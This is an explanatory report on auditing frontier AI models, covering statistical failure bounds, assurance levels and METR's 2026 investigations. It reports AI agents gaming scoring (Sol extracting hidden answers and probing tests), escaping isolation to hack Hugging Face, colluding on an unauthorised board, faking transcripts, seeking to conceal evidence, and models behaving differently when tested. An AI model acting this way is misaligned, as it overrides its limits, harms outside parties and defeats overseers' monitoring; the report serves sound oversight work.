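For many harms the auditor wants to know how often a model fails instead of how much it can do. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 independent trials of a chatbot and sees no failures. If the chance of failure in each use is p, the chance of getting through all 1,000 without one is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

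(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, more than 95% of 1,000-trial tests would turn up at least one failure, so an auditor who finds none can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if people use the chatbot 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.3% means about 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be far smaller, or even zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to tell. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30 million trials without a failure. How low the bound needs to be depends on the harm the failures cause, since 30,000 clumsy translations a day might be tolerable but 30,000 dangerous answers about drug doses would not.

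The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of the same prompt often are not. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Suppose the auditor reached 1,000 trials by running 50 prompts 20 times each. If the chatbot responds to each prompt the same way every time, the auditor has only 50 trials' worth of evidence, and the upper bound rises to about 5.8%, or 580,000 failures a day.

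Even independent trials can give misleading results if they differ from real use. UK AISI tested whether 17 text models would admit to being an AI when asked directly, and the share of replies that did so ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, compared with 10–18% for the choice of model. A team that writes every prompt in its own style could therefore get precise results that do not apply to the public. Real users also hold long conversations, write in other languages and sometimes keep trying until a safeguard fails.

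Test results can also overstate how often a model fails in everyday use. AILuminate's prompts are hazardous by design, and most people never ask a chatbot how to build a weapon, so multiplying the benchmark's failure percentage by the number of daily uses would give too high an estimate of daily failures.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects the test. When evaluators checked whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter users' political views, the model replied, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Fortune (2025) reported that the evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy", but models can detect better-made tests too. Researchers from Apollo Research and the training programme MATS gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*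 describes the models as surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

One of the subtler cues is text that evaluators write into a model's earlier replies to see how it continues. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, noticed planted text that went against its preferences in 9–35% of cases, with no false positives. Models also often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning a problem.

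A model's behaviour can also depend on who appears to be testing it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with Transluce, found that leading models could report less confidence in their own behaviour, and treat possibly harmful requests with less suspicion, when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this was no longer visible in newer models.

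If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the 0.3% bound applies only to its behaviour under test, and more trials of the same kind will not extend it to ordinary use. Dish, an add-on to Petri, is designed to remove the cues that reveal a test by using the same instructions and surrounding software as the real product. This makes the set-up more realistic, but it offers little protection against a model that recognises the evaluator.

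### Models that exploit the scoring

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would determine its score.

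The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the evidence on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

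METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI had shared other benchmark scores and the model was unlikely to be far ahead of the long-term trend. That reasoning is sensible, but it relies partly on the company's own figures. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

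METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly enough for people to notice. OpenAI had also caught and shared incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because training might have taught it to avoid detection rather than to behave better.

### Leaked answers and outgrown tests

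A published test can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well only because it has seen the answers. An auditor cannot easily rule this out. METR keeps some tasks private and runs open models only through suppliers that agree not to store the data.

Even private tasks can become too easy, and a test can locate a model's limit only if the model fails some of it. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite had too few tasks of that length. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that this kind of horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra then scored almost perfectly on their tests, so they could say only that its horizon was between eight minutes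 and an hour.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Models may soon become too capable for the new tasks as well, since time horizons were already doubling about every seven months when METR introduced the measure.

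Harder tasks are slow and expensive to make, because skilled people must spend days on each one to measure how long it takes. Many of the most important tasks also have no answer that a program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers judge the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers found none of them useful, although newer models came much closer than those of a year earlier. Human judgement lets METR test work that resembles real research, but a different team of judges might disagree.

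The same result shows the current limits of automated auditing. Models can run thousands of test conversations and search the transcripts, which no nonprofit has the staff to do by hand. People still have to decide which tests are worth running and check that the judge model classifies deception as they would.

### Evidence from real use

An auditor could avoid some of these problems by studying how models behave outside tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use do not let auditors anticipate new problems, so sampling can supplement tests but not replace them.

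Records of real work can also show that a test score overstates a model's ability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original, more easily checked tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with time horizons projected from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough, because other people estimated the benchmark horizons from a broader index of scores and the companies decided for themselves what counted as a task and a success. Still, differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

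The companies hold these records, so an auditor needs deeper access to use them. METR argues that no test before release can establish whether a model has learned to evade a company's monitoring, because the auditor would have to examine the company's internal systems. METR obtained such access to review how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence that are missing, but readers cannot check whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

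## Audit standards and levels of assurance

The fourth premise holds only if a standard defines what counts as an acceptable result. An auditor might establish exactly how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses, but someone still has to decide how often is too often. Writers on AI auditing use "standard" for three things: criteria that a system or organisation must meet, rules for conducting an audit, and requirements for the auditor. Only the criteria can determine whether a result is acceptable, while the rules and requirements give people reason to trust the result.

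### Criteria, rules and requirements

ForHumanity, the charity that trains AI auditors, writes criteria for certifying AI systems and the organisations that run them. A criterion is useful for certification only if two competent auditors would reach the same verdict with it. ForHumanity (2026) also publishes advice for organisations that buy AI systems instead of building them, and one of its goals for buyers is "robust monitoring". That is reasonable advice, but an auditor could not pass or fail a buyer on it, because it might describe a weekly check of error rates or a dashboard that nobody opens. A workable criterion would be closer to "a named employee reviews the error rate for each group every month and can suspend the system", because an auditor can ask for the employee's name and the minutes of the reviews.

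A buyer could meet that criterion and still do harm. For example, the benefits agency could hold its monthly review, note that it was wrongly suspending payments to one in 12 single-parent households, and keep suspending them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how a system is built and used and the outcomes it produces.

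Frontier developers write many of the criteria they are audited against. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company's conduct with its own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also lists confirming such claims as one use of an outside assessment. A published claim gives the auditor something definite to test, and the company can hardly object that a standard it set itself is unfair. But because the company decides what to claim, it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

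Nonprofits have made more progress on rules for conducting evaluations. One set is AEF-1, the standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce chairs. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the main rules when it tests a model for biological risks:

- It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and reports publicly if its access was inadequate.
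- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports.
- It sometimes accepts money from a developer to cover costs, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses the payment.
- It shows developers the report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information. They have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.
- If it redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

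In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* proposed further conditions for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company. These evaluators would have the same access as highly privileged employees, and could speak privately with relevant staff and contact the company's board directly. Companies would embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements. Companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, privacy, customers' information, security or public safety. Evaluators would also need funding that continues after an unwelcome finding and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

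The same letter sets requirements for the auditor. A frontier developer should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, or have any other significant business with it.

Auditors should also have to meet competence requirements. Brundage and colleagues want a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for particular skills. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that evaluators of general-purpose models should have.

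Neither AEF-1 nor accreditation determines how dangerous a model has to be to fail. If an accredited evaluator follows AEF-1 exactly and finds that a model gives beginners useful help with 30% of the steps in making a dangerous virus, the evaluator's conduct is a good reason to believe the figure, but someone still has to decide whether 30% is too much.

### AVERI's four assurance levels

Readers of an audit also need to know how much confidence its conclusion deserves. In other industries, auditors offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage, who heads AVERI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. A high level means that the auditor is highly confident in the conclusion, which could in principle be that the company's safeguards are poor.

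The levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might approve a company's main chatbot and never see a riskier model that staff use internally. The company might change a filter or add a new tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat, for instance, might carry them out for an agent as a series of small steps. The public product might be well protected while the computers that store the model's parameters are easy to break into.

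| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and key staff | Most of the company's statements | The checks found no glaring problem in this system | A few weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal data from key systems; samples of logs; records of safety decisions; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company followed its policies in the areas examined | Months at least |
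| AAL-3, high | The internals of all models; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company's claims are very likely true | Several years |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Continuous |

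The lower and higher levels differ mainly in how well they deal with dishonesty. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but will probably miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They still recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

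Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. At those prices, METR's 2024 revenue of $13.6 million would have paid for at most 13 AAL-2 audits.

### Why the two highest levels are not yet feasible

Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The technical obstacle is that an auditor who doubts a company's honesty cannot rely on records the company can edit. At AAL-3, the auditor needs a full account of how the company used its computing power, with cryptographic evidence that nobody has altered it. This is hard to produce because the company must trace the purpose of work spread across huge numbers of chips. AAL-4 adds checks on the chips, including taking samples apart to look for tampering, and logging software with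 a mathematical proof of correctness.

The organisations needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are also missing. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors who stay for years, payment from someone other than the company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 requires separate teams with no shared weakness that could compromise them all, and probably a government to give them authority. The field has a few hundred full-time specialists, too few to staff many such audits.

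The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) found in September that most outside evaluators still lacked access to developers' live internal systems. Embedding evaluators would remove part of the obstacle, but false records sometimes mislead senior employees and can also mislead an evaluator with the same access.

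### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer announces that every unreleased model gets a safety review before its staff use it. The claim matters because a dangerous model can cause harm inside the company before any customer sees it. The auditor first has to settle what the claim covers. A developer may produce dozens of slightly different versions of one model, and it may be unclear whether each version needs its own review or whether "use" includes a short test by the team that built it.

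At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy, asks the responsible manager how it works and confirms that the model being audited has a review on file. The auditor can report finding no sign that staff used this model too early. For the company's other models, the auditor relies entirely on what the company says.

With AAL-2 access, the auditor can pick 20 models at random from the company's list of internal models and compare the date of each review with the first use recorded in the logs. Finding even one model that staff used before its review would disprove the claim. Twenty clean results would not prove it, because up to about 14% of the models on a long list could still have been used without a prior review, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 chatbot trials. The auditor also cannot sample a model that the company left off the list.

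An AAL-3 audit addresses both problems. Software could check every model on the list and raise an alarm whenever staff began using one with no review on file. The auditor could also compare the list with the company's computing records, where a large unlisted model would show up as unexplained chip use. A small hidden project might still escape notice, such as retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards, which takes far less computing power than building a new one.

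AAL-4 is designed to catch small projects too, even if managers try to hide them. Inspectors would arrive without warning, separate teams would check the hardware records, and employees could earn a reward for reporting undeclared computing work.

At any of these levels, however, the auditor could confirm the claim even if each review was only a manager's ten-minute look at a form. With better access, the auditor would see how short the reviews were, but would still need a criterion for what a review must include before calling them inadequate.

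### How audits of DNA software complied with a weak standard

Forensic laboratories already have a detailed standard for checking probabilistic genotyping software, but it has not prevented weak audits. This software helps interpret complex DNA evidence, such as a mixture from several people. An analyst enters data from the crime-scene sample and from a suspect's DNA, along with an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample, and the program calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did instead. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, announced in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in over 690,000 cases.

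A laboratory must run its own tests of the software before using it on real cases. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat these tests as audits in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*. The laboratory running them also wants to use the software, so they are not third-party audits. One aim is to establish an operational range, the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown that the software works acceptably. If the software often went wrong on mixtures from five people, for instance, the laboratory should not use it on them. Two federal courts have excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the laboratory's range.

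The standard for these tests, ASB 018, dates from 2020. A standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences wrote it under national rules that require openness, balance and consensus. Jin and colleagues compared five public audit reports with its formal requirements and concluded that all five could count as compliant. They then worked out from the standard and its factsheet what the drafters had wanted the audits to achieve, and looked for the same things in the reports. The audits fell short at every stage, from choosing what to examine to communicating the results:

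- The drafters wanted laboratories to test the whole process, including the people in it, but the audits mostly measured the software. An analyst's estimate of the number of contributors strongly affects the likelihood ratio, so a test that always supplied the correct number would miss an important source of error.
- The drafters wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever it failed. The reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits.
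- The drafters wanted outsiders to be able to evaluate the work, but the reports left out details that an outsider would need to check it.

Jin and colleagues attribute these gaps to the wording of ASB 018, which leaves important terms undefined. The standard also treats the parts of an audit as separate tasks, so a laboratory can record errors without letting them affect its decision about when to use the software. Where the standard uses the words "address" or "consider," laboratories can comply with little or no testing.

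The study shows that compliance with ASB 018 is poor evidence that a laboratory has found the limits of its software. Five reports cannot establish how common the problem is, and the study does not show that the software gives wrong answers. Courts may treat compliance as stronger evidence than it is. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted compliance in favour of letting a jury see the results.

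Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard state who must do what, and which tests are the minimum. They also recommend including people other than the standard's intended users in the drafting, because those users tend to want flexibility. In criminal cases, these people could include defence lawyers. AEF-1 carries a similar risk, since evaluators wrote it for evaluators. Bak-Coleman complains that its drafters ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of its 39 references are to their own work.

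### Audit washing

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit. A judge who hears that a program complies with a national standard may not ask the hard questions they might ask if they knew nobody had tested it. An official standard can make such audit washing worse by giving a poor audit a respectable label. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Researchers have raised similar concerns about New York City's hiring law.

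Companies do not have to lie for this to happen. Suppose a regulator required the benefits agency to have equal error rates for single-parent and other households. The agency could comply by wrongly flagging 8.5% of the other 40,000 households as well. The number of households wrongly losing money would rise from 1,700 to 4,250, and an auditor who checked only the gap between the groups would have to approve the system.

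The AI Now Institute objects more broadly that auditors who work from narrow criteria ask how well a system performs, but not whether anyone should have built it. In the benefits example, a family might reasonably object to the agency suspending payments before anyone has investigated, even if the model is accurate. AI Now also objects to who bears the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but companies can sell most AI systems without first doing this, and the people harmed have to find the evidence.

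Supporters of common standards reply that they make weak audits visible and comparable. The genotyping study offers good evidence for this. Jin and colleagues could identify what the laboratories had left out because ASB 018 specified what its drafters wanted. Bak-Coleman could criticise AEF-1's checklist because evaluators had filled it in and published the answers. If every audit of a frontier developer carried an assurance level, an investor could see that one company had undergone three weeks of testing and another a year of inspection. Without common terms, both companies could announce that they had passed an independent audit.

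The reply works only if auditors publish enough detail for outsiders to check the assurance level they claim. The five genotyping reports were public, but frontier developers and evaluators often keep their terms private, so an auditor could describe an AAL-1 examination as AAL-2. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Even published reports need competent readers. It took a team of specialists to find the gaps in the laboratories' audits, and a busy judge is unlikely to do the same work.

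Better standards can also answer part of AI Now's objection about the burden of proof. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds evidence. Silence would then count against the company. But this rule applies only once an audit has begun, and it does not stop a company from selling an unaudited system. An auditor also could not decide whether the benefits agency should suspend payments before it investigates, unless lawmakers had first adopted a criterion for this.

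## Nonprofit investigations inside frontier AI companies

During 2026, several frontier developers let METR study unreleased models and internal records that outside testers could not otherwise have obtained. Its two largest investigations that year are good tests of how much a nonprofit can learn when companies cooperate and how much the companies' terms limit what it can examine and publish.

### The Frontier Risk Report

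The first investigation was a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the four weeks from 16 February. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on its own without any human's knowledge or approval.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. Because METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, it can repeat the exercise without waiting for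 a product launch.

METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. For motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power. As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

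METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months. It wrote in its progress report that its broad access had let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

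The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But a company could leave the trial silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and the company with the most damaging private report would have had the most reason to leave. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew.

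The companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That probably made it easier for rivals to take part in the same study, but it made the report less useful for accountability. A regulator could not tell from it which company had the weakest controls, so no single company had to answer for the findings.

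### The Hugging Face investigation

The second investigation concerned a real incident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, agents escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the people leading the security response in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI discovered the wider activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

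Two months after METR warned of growing danger, the agents spent days on projects that no human had authorised. This was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the test runs itself.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR responded by urging AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The team of two METR employees and one Redwood researcher on contract to METR reported its findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning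 and collaboration*.

The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

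These limits excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which dated back to May, and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also left out three questions that METR had previously proposed for investigations of this kind: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies.

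### How METR checked whether it had enough records

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording an agent's reasoning and actions, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries. Much of this arrived too late to analyse properly, so they wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

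OpenAI invited the investigators back in early August. This time they tested how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so an account based on the transcripts could have missed important events.

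For a third visit in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages, matched 99 of them to agents in the enlarged collection, and concluded that agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the messages. The sample supports a slightly more cautious figure, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%, but either figure would be a great improvement on 30%.

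Under AVERI's assurance levels, an auditor with moderate access has to trust that the company's samples are representative. In this investigation, the investigators could measure how much data was missing, although they still relied on OpenAI's copy of the message board. They also needed OpenAI to provide the missing data. When they requested a broader set after the first visit, OpenAI initially preferred to continue with the existing data because assembling the rest would take much longer. If OpenAI had not changed its mind, the investigators could only have reported that most of the evidence was missing.

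By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had spoken with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to have broken in more to learn how the test was scored than to steal solutions to it, which was the reason OpenAI had first reported.

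Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they got the answers. Hundreds of agents attacked another company's computers to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

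The correction matters because the two explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents had only been trying to get the solutions, a company could reduce the danger by hiding them better. Agents that will do almost anything to make an impossible task look finished have to be trained to stop. OpenAI has since said it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and then asking for help or stopping safely.

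The agents' reasoning also showed that many understood the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. Hugging Face could study the intrusion from its own logs, but could not have learned the agents' reasoning from them. The strongest argument for voluntary access is that without it, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of why its agents behaved as they did.

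### Missing and falsified records

Even the final collection had gaps. Some agents communicated through other channels. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some ended early. The investigators believed they had a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

Some of the records were also false. Agents had researched ways to tamper with their own transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts contained actions or results that an agent had faked. Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they would have been less likely to notice a skilful one. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to some of the company's systems and could have altered the entries. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try to edit or delete messages but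 never succeed.

Like a financial auditor, an auditor of AI agents has to consider whether managers have altered the records. The auditor also has to consider whether the agents have altered them, even if the company is completely honest.

### Relying on AI for the analysis

The amount of material was a more serious problem. Three investigators had six days on site, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read. At that length, reading 1,300 transcripts would take one person 65 years of full-time work.

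They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These agents searched the transcripts for specific kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and spot-checked the results, but they often had to defer to the agents' judgement. For some searches, they did not have time to read much of the analysis.

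Some of the errors they caught were large. One agent overlooked a lot of data when preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

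Sol was also an awkward choice because it had taken part in the attack, supplying about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. A version of the report was posted on LessWrong, a forum much used by AI safety researchers, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. A commenter there asked whether METR could have used another company's models. Another model might have shared some of Sol's faults, but people could have checked the points where the two disagreed.

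The findings are therefore not equally reliable. The investigators could count messages and trace a sample of them to their writers, so the scale of the collaboration is well established. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans has much weaker support, because it depends on a model noticing subtle deception by other agents, some of them copies of itself, and treating it as important. Wijk and colleagues accept that stronger examples of deception may exist.

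### Monitoring reviews and changes at OpenAI

METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and found weaknesses in both. OpenAI has since said it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), but METR had not evaluated that claim.

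OpenAI had announced broader changes in August, after the break-in. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. The monitoring system automatically alerts staff, who are expected to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation for test computers, paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

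The sixth premise calls for changes like these, but it is hard to tell how many resulted from METR's work. OpenAI attributes them to the incident and to the abilities of its next model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits METR and Redwood with informing the company's own analysis, which also drew on outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI would probably have tightened its security without a nonprofit's help after its agents broke into another company's computers. METR's monitoring tests are more likely to have caused change, because OpenAI patched weaknesses that METR had found. In both cases, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own statements that the remedies work.

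### Cooperation on the company's terms

METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, and apart from the personal ties already discussed, the main threat to its independence came from OpenAI's control over access and publication. METR's agreements in 2026 gave companies different powers:

| Investigation | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact its own information or leave silently, but not block the public report | Four companies stayed, and METR removed some supporting details |
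| Hugging Face, August | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts from agents' reasoning; METR's private report had over 100 |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment risk, October | Redact any part or block publication | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information, but not stop METR from disclosing that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

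Anthropic had a veto over the October review but did not use it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight because they saw only Anthropic's internal report, and they expect different terms in future. Anthropic withheld far more from the November assessment, although it had weaker powers over publication. That assessment drew on much more sensitive material, so the extent of the redactions depends on what an investigator has seen as well as on the contract.

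METR has also disagreed with a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. AP (2026) reported a finding from the assessment METR published the same day, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

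Critics answer that a company can influence an investigator even if it deletes nothing from the report. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without undergoing one. OpenAI could redact the report, withdraw the free use of its models, or invite someone else next time. Accident investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board do not need an airline's invitation. The commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Other readers were glad to have any account besides OpenAI's.

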